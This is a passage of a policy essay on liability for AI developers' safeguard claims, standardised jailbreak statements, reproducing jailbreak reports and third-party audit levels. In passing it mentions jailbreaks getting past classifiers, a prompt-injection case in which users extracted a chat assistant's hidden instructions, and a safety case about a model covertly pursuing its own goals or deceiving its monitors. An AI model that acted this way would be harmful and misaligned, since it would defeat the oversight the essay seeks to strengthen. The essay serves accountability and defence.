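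The law can make it worse for a company to lack records than to have embarrassing ones. Under the False Claims Act, deliberate ignorance is no defense. The Code of Practice requires signatories to keep their safety documentation for at least ten years. Whistleblower rewards also help. Lenore's share of the Illumina settlement, about 19%, gave an insider a strong reason to come forward. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI companies from retaliation but doesn't pay them.

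Courts should also not treat every internal report of a jailbreak as proof of wrongdoing. A developer that finds 50 jailbreaks and repairs 49 may be safer than one that finds two. Courts should instead ask what the developer did with each report and whether its public claims still matched what it knew.

### Choosing a liability rule

A rule that covers only statements is the easiest to enforce, because a regulator can act before anyone is harmed and without tracing an attack or estimating uplift. But the rule doesn't compensate victims, and its penalties have to be large enough to deter companies. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate, the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 equals about eight minutes of revenue. The maximum under the EU AI Act would be about $2 billion if the rate continued for a year.

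Suppose an exaggerated claim lets a developer release a model early and earn an extra $50 million, and regulators catch one such claim in ten. The penalty would have to reach $500 million to cancel the expected profit. A $1 million penalty would have an expected cost of $100,000. Reputational damage and lost contracts add to that cost, but a legislature that relies on them has little reason to set a penalty.

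Strict liability would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful. This would give them a reason to consider how many people might misuse a model, how much damage those people might do and whether to release it at all. A court judging a developer's precautions may never examine those questions. Courts wouldn't need to decide how many hours of red-teaming are enough, but they would still have to decide which attacks the model caused. Developers might also refuse useful work on security or biology to avoid liability.

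The threat of liability also weakens once the damage exceeds what a company can pay. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand. A catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year has an expected cost of $1 billion per year. A company that could lose only $131 billion would face an expected cost of $131 million per year, so it would have too little reason to prevent the catastrophe. Smaller developers would have even less to lose.

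For most harm, negligence seems the better rule, provided plaintiffs get some help with proof. It takes account of how burdensome a precaution would have been, and it lets a careful developer release a useful model without becoming liable to every victim of cybercrime. But nobody has settled what reasonable care requires. A safety case could serve as evidence, since it records what the developer relied on and what would have changed its mind. If the developer has no such record, or has destroyed the relevant logs, the court should presume that it was careless unless it proves otherwise.

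A false statement should remain a wrong in itself, with penalties that grow with the developer's revenue. Otherwise a developer that misled everyone about its safeguards would owe nothing until someone suffered an attack.

Legislatures could offer a safe harbor, or limited protection from liability, in exchange for disclosure. Ohio has had a similar law since 2018, which gives companies a defense to some data-breach lawsuits if their security programs follow a recognized framework. For AI, a developer whose claim turned out to be wrong could face a lower maximum penalty if it had stated the claim precisely, published the tests behind it and corrected it promptly when new evidence appeared. The developer would lose this protection once it knew the claim was false and left it in place. Someone would also have to check the tests, because a company can falsely say it follows a standard, as the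 government alleged Illumina did.

Such a safe harbor should limit penalties for mistaken statements without removing compensation for injuries, because even a prompt correction by the developer doesn't help a victim if it comes after the attack.

Insurance could cover part of the compensation and give another party a reason to scrutinize the developer's claims. An insurer that expected to pay for harm from jailbreaks would want to know how long they take to find and repair, and could charge more when the evidence was weak. But insurers have few past losses on which to base their prices. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

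The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 now requires each reactor operator to buy $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings total coverage to about $16 billion. Congress decides how to handle costs above that. For the most serious accidents, operators give up most of their legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

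A similar fund for the largest AI developers would justify strict liability for catastrophic harm, where victims most need certainty and a single company is least able to pay. It would also give each developer a reason to watch its competitors' safeguards, since it would have to pay part of the damages if they failed. The cap would shift the remaining risk to the public, as it does for nuclear power, so developers should have to give up something in return. It would be reasonable to require them to allow independent access to their test results, both before and after an accident.

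## What an accountable safeguard claim should contain

A law that rewards developers for precise safeguard claims needs a standard for what such a claim contains. Software makers already publish claims in a fixed form, the VEX statement. The case for copying that form rests on five premises:

1. A claim can apply to one fixed version of a product.
2. It can name what it rules out.
3. Outsiders can check it.
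4. Anyone who finds an error can reproduce it and record it.
5. A correction reaches the people who relied on the claim.

All five hold less well for a hosted AI model than for ordinary software, though developers could close some of the gaps.

### Fixed versions

Anyone can check whether a software file matches the one its maker tested by comparing hashes, short codes that change whenever the file changes. But the name of a hosted model only directs a request to a service. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a provider can change the weights, hidden instructions, misuse classifiers or hardware behind the name without announcing it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then reversed it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model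 days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied.

Ristea and Mavroudis then measured such changes using codes that OpenAI attached to answers. Each code identified the configuration that produced the answer. Between March and May 2026 they sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names. The number of different codes ranged from 37 for one dated version of GPT-4o to 223 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's most common code appeared in only 7.2% of answers. If a tester and a customer had each sent GPT-4.1 a request at a random moment in those two months, the chance that both answers carried the same code would therefore have been at most 7.2%.

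OpenAI hasn't documented exactly what the code depends on. New hardware might change it without affecting what the model refuses, and outsiders can't tell a harmless change from an important one. OpenAI has also left the code out of its newer interface.

A developer has to update its classifiers quickly when someone finds a jailbreak, so it should not freeze the system. It could instead give each combination of weights, instructions, classifiers and account rules a release number, show that number with every answer, and keep a copy of each release for testers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing each new configuration with the previous one, using regression tests (repeats of earlier tests) and performance indicators with alert thresholds. A claim could then cover every release that passes the same tests.

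Customers would still have to trust the release number. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest running the model in a sealed area of the hardware that attaches a signed proof to each answer, showing which configuration produced it without revealing the weights. This would require expensive infrastructure that doesn't yet exist for commercial AI, and a provider that controlled the whole process could still cheat. Outsiders can also compare a model's answers to a set of questions over time, but a provider that recognizes the questions can tune a changed system to answer them as before.

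### Naming what the claim rules out

A VEX statement is about one known flaw. A safeguard claim also has to cover jailbreaks that nobody has found yet, so an AI developer can't support it by ruling out a list of known flaws. The developer can state that a particular jailbreak no longer works on a certain release, much like a VEX statement. It can also claim that attackers can't complete specific harmful tasks by any technique, which is more useful but much harder to support.

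The VEX format itself allows either. CISA lets whoever writes a VEX statement create an identifier for the flaw it describes, so a developer could number jailbreaks or classes of harmful tasks itself. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI*, by Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, generates VEX statements for the software components of AI agents by observing which ones run, but it repeats the common, mistaken view that VEX can't describe a flaw without an existing identifier.

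If every developer numbered jailbreaks separately, one that works on five models might have five numbers. The CVE system prevents this duplication in software, but NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that it doesn't suit model behavior. A CVE describes a weakness that violates a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is still working as designed, like a database that runs malicious commands passed on by an insecure web application. It also argues that numbering a weakness all models share wouldn't help anyone fix it. NVIDIA makes one possible exception for a model deliberately poisoned during training, because the hidden behavior is specific to one identifiable file.

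Official practice is mostly consistent with this. In a briefing to the CVE Board (2025), the program's AI working group emphasized that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy and generally doesn't assign CVEs to flaws on its own servers.

Other security writers object that defenders need a common language for these failures. Resilient Cyber compares jailbreaking a model to exploiting a vulnerability and argues that organizations need a standard way to discuss the severity of a problem that will never be fully solved. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* accepts that AI failures do not fit the CVE system well, because the same prompt can produce different answers and the cause may be in the model, its data or its hosting.

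NVIDIA's argument is convincing for a file of weights but weaker for a product like Fable 5, which combines a model with classifiers meant to stop harmful requests. NVIDIA blames the application when a malicious query goes undetected, and a hosted product such as this is an application.

A better reason not to use CVEs is that a jailbreak often harms someone other than the product's owner or users. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 29 CVE records for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions. In the latest, from November 2026, users could make a product's chat assistant reveal its hidden instructions, which breaches the product's confidentiality. But when a jailbroken model writes an exploit for a stranger's server, it does not breach the security of its developer's own systems.

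Numbering jailbreaks in a separate public series would avoid stretching the definition of a CVE. AI companies may soon have experience assigning numbers to flaws, because the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let them assign CVEs to the software vulnerabilities their models find.

### Checking, reproducing and correcting

Customers can't inspect the files of a hosted model, and the terms of use may forbid them to attack it. Developers can't always publish their tests. A software exploit loses most of its danger once people have installed the patch, but accurate instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous. A developer could give tests involving such instructions only to an outside laboratory and publish a hash of the test file. The hash wouldn't reveal the questions, but it would let the laboratory confirm later that nobody had replaced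 them with easier ones.

Random outputs make errors harder to reproduce. A jailbreak that works on 20% of tries will fail on its first replay four times out of five, and a developer needs 14 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work. After a repair, the developer needs about 300 failed tries in a row to show with 95% confidence that the jailbreak's success rate is below 1%. A jailbreak report should therefore give the number of tries and successes, as well as the model release tested.

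Few forms for reporting AI flaws collect enough detail. To fix a flaw, developers need to know the model's version and how and where the user accessed it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most forms either collected only the model's name or left the other details to free text.

Hosting makes corrections easier because the developer can repair the product for every customer at once. But some people who rely on a safeguard claim have no account, and other developers' models may have the same weakness. Longpre and colleagues found that organizations don't by default pass on the reports they receive, so whoever finds a flaw has to contact each developer. FLARE-AI can send one machine-readable report to several developers. Developers could publish corrections in a similar form, so that customers' software can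 check for them automatically.

Developers can therefore adopt the VEX format now. But until they number their releases and let outsiders test them, their statements about safeguards will deserve less trust than a software maker's statement that its product contains no Java.

### The five justifications applied to AI models

| VEX justification | Counterpart for an AI model | Example | What would refute it |
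|---|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The model never learned the ability | A developer filtered a subject out of the training data | A tester elicits the ability without teaching it |
| Vulnerable code not present | The developer removed the ability | A developer used an unlearning method | Retraining on unrelated text restores the ability |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | Users can't reach the ability through the interface | A model sorts emails, and users see only one of ten labels | Some route returns the model's full text |
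| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | Attackers can't steer the model | A model summarizes readings from a factory's own sensors | An outsider gets instructions into the readings |
| Inline mitigations already exist | A safeguard blocks harmful use | Classifiers screen requests to a chatbot | A jailbreak gets past the safeguard |

The email sorter shows how a developer can make a strong claim about a dangerous model by restricting the product. The model may be able to write exploits, but users never see its text. An attacker who could steer it might make it spell out an exploit in labels. But each label carries only about 3.3 bits, so a 2,000-byte exploit would take about 4,800 emails, which a limit on emails per sender could block. The developer of a general-purpose assistant can't restrict the product this way, because customers want it to accept any text and answer freely.

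Most current claims about dangerous capabilities in hosted models are therefore of the last kind in the table. They include Anthropic's claims about Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and OpenAI's claims about GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. The main exceptions are claims that a model falls below an ability threshold and claims about open-weight models.

Blocking is the weakest of the five reasons, since anyone who gets past the block can still use the ability. Even so, CISA requires that attackers be unable to subvert the protection. Anthropic and OpenAI both expect some jailbreaks to do so, which means neither could mark its model "not affected" under CISA's definition. An honest statement needs a status that VEX lacks, such as "limited", and a figure for the remaining risk.

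### A complete statement

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how hard it is to assess a claim that leaves out basic facts. Six reviewers spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. They couldn't tell whether the argument covered the model alone or also its tools and guardrails, or how long it would remain valid. "Internal deployment" could have meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The document didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to write their own definition. They still considered the document more explicit than most developers' public arguments.

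The following statement answers such questions for an imaginary model, Larch 3, and fills in every term of the inequality for safeguard claims.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | ExampleAI/SC-7, version 1, issued November 30, 2026 |
| Status | Limited |
| System | Larch 3, release 3.4, in the public app and API, and later releases that pass the same regression tests. Excludes the fine-tuning service. |
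| Capability | Writing a working exploit for a known flaw in widely used server software when no exploit is public |
| Attackers | One person with professional security skills, ordinary accounts and $10,000, working for up to ten days |
| Claim | Larch 3 raises this person's chance of success by at most 10 percentage points. |
| Baseline | Tools and AI models available to the public on November 2, 2026 |
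| Type of claim | Blocked by a mitigation. Without safeguards, the model completes 8 of the 12 test tasks. |
| Evidence | Thirty testers worked separately for ten days each. None completed a task. |
| Tester and access | An outside laboratory tested release 3.4 from November 2 to 13. Testers could automate attacks, replace banned accounts and see the classifiers' verdicts. |
| Known exceptions | Three testers got help with locating a flaw but not with exploiting it. The claim doesn't cover stolen weights or people who get a working jailbreak from someone else. |
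| Expiry date | February 28, 2027 |
| Events that force a review | New weights or account rules, a failed regression test, a confirmed jailbreak on any test task, a new public tool for finding jailbreaks, or evidence of real misuse |
| Signed by | Jane Doe, chief safety officer, who is also responsible for corrections |

The limit of 10 percentage points comes from the test. With thirty failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success with Larch 3 is 9.5%, and the increase over the baseline can't be larger than that. The bound holds only if the testers are at least as capable as the attackers the statement describes.

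Thirty failures can't support a limit below ten percentage points. If 200 such people tried, that limit would allow for up to 20 additional successes. To bring it down to one point, Example AI would need about 300 testers who all failed, or an estimate based on other evidence, which it should label as an estimate.

### When a jailbreak report arrives

On January 12, 2027, a researcher reports that after six days of work she got release 3.4 to write a working exploit in 3 of 20 tries.

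| Date | Status | What happens | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 12 | Under investigation | Example AI issues version 2 of the statement and sends the report to the laboratory. | Everyone who follows the statement, without details of the technique |
| January 13 | Withdrawn | The laboratory completes 2 of the 12 tasks with the technique. Example AI sends all requests about exploits to a weaker model. | Customers, government testers, the makers of the affected software, and two developers whose models have the same weakness |
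| January 15 | Withdrawn, with this jailbreak blocked | Release 3.5 blocks the technique in 300 consecutive tries. | The same people, while the public learns the jailbreak's number, severity and dates |
| February 19 | Limited | Thirty new testers have attacked release 3.5 for ten days each, and all have failed. | Everyone who follows the statement |

One success doesn't refute the limit of 10 percentage points, because many other people may have tried and failed. But anyone who obtained the technique could succeed quickly, so Example AI has to withdraw the claim before it knows whether the technique has spread. Early notice also helps customers. A hospital that had put off patching a server because no exploit was public could install the patch on January 13.

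The 300 failures support only the narrow claim that this technique now works less than 1% of the time, and they don't restore the original claim. If Example AI counted the researcher as a thirty-first tester, the upper bound would rise to about 14%, above the stated limit. That bound would be too high if hundreds of others had tried and failed, but the company doesn't know how many people tried, so it needs the new test in February.

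### Who should check the statement

Example AI wrote the statement and chose the laboratory, so customers need a reason to trust both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much auditors can see and how much they have to take on trust.

| Level | Access | What an auditor could conclude | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
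|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months with the system, including with classifiers off, and limited internal information | Testers found no sign that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks. | Abilities that require skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months with internal records, staff and versions without safeguards | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules. | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
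| AAL-3 | Several years, with access to any system or decision | The company had no large undisclosed training runs. | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars per year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even if it had tried to cheat. | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars per year |

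The test of Larch 3 corresponds roughly to AAL-1. Auditors would need AAL-2 to confirm that customers receive the release the laboratory tested, which they would do by comparing statistical signatures of the tested release and the one customers receive. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

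Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded AVERI, the think tank that led this work. AVERI expects accounting firms, testing firms and startups to do the auditing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, two of whose staff co-wrote the paper.

A compliance review checks only whether a developer follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a minimalist and a comprehensive version. In the minimalist version, a large accounting firm looks at documents such as organization charts, and the developer announces only that a review took place. In the comprehensive version, domain experts also examine the technical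 systems, and the developer publishes a summary every year and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. A customer would learn almost nothing about jailbreaks from the minimalist review. Even the comprehensive one would be of little use if the framework were so vague that almost any conduct complied with it.

Audits and reviews usually describe a system at one point in time, and a safety case can also go out of date. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case keeps testing after release and recalculates the risk. Safety assurance researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases should start much earlier, during development, and continue until the system is retired. They note that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests. For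 an AI model, such a case would include decisions about training data and about which abilities to develop at all.

Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate become invalid automatically after an important change. They suggest checking governance and other slow-changing things once or twice a year, releases and incidents as they occur, and the hosted system's behavior continuously. Nobody has agreed on which changes are important enough to invalidate a certificate. If every classifier update suspended a claim, customers would soon ignore the suspensions, but a loose rule would leave claims in force after serious changes. For Larch 3, the decision depends on the results of regression tests, so the auditor should choose the tests and keep some of them secret from Example AI.

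Cost is a weak objection to audits for the largest companies, but a $1 million audit could be prohibitive for a small developer. That is a reason to require audits only for models with dangerous capabilities.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. An auditor with working jailbreaks or model weights would be an attractive target. To reduce this risk, auditors can work on the developer's premises, limit each person to part of the material, and publish their conclusions without the details. But the public then has to trust the auditor, who may want to keep the developer as a client.

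Box-ticking may be the hardest problem to prevent. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case rubber-stamps a decision. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation, and they don't want audited companies to pay their auditors directly. The oversight body could also publish how many of the statements each auditor approved turned out to be false. That would give auditors a reason to look for failures, provided researchers could report jailbreaks without the auditor's permission.

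### Stronger claims, stronger evidence

The stronger a developer's claim, the more evidence the developer should have to provide, and the more serious the consequences should be if the claim is false. The following scale is a proposal for how the rules should work, not a description of existing practice.

| Claim | Evidence the developer should need | Consequence if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
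| "We use safeguards against cyberattacks" | A list of the safeguards and what they cover | A public correction, and a penalty if the developer knew |
| "Testers found no universal jailbreak" | A full test report that identifies the system tested | A penalty for misstating or omitting important facts |
| "This class of attacker gains at most this much" | A complete statement, outside tests of the released version and an AAL-2 audit | A reduced penalty after a prompt correction, and a much larger one if the developer leaves the claim in place |
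| "The model lacks this ability", for open weights | Outside experts' attempts to restore the ability by retraining, before release | The same penalties, plus payment for warning and helping defenders, since nobody can recall the model |
| "Nobody can reach this ability", for a general-purpose hosted model | No available evidence would be enough | Regulators should treat the claim as misleading from the start |

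These consequences would be in addition to compensation for anyone the model helped to harm.

Such a scale could encourage developers to make only weak claims. The law should therefore set a minimum claim based on what the model can do without its safeguards. The developer of a hosted model that can build exploits for well-defended systems should have to make the claim in the third row, with numbers, or withhold the model from the public. A developer whose model can do little harm could make the claim in the first row or no claim at all.

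Large customers could apply much of this scale without waiting for legislation. A government agency or hospital group could require a complete statement before buying access, and a contract that obliges the developer to report changes and withdrawals within a day.
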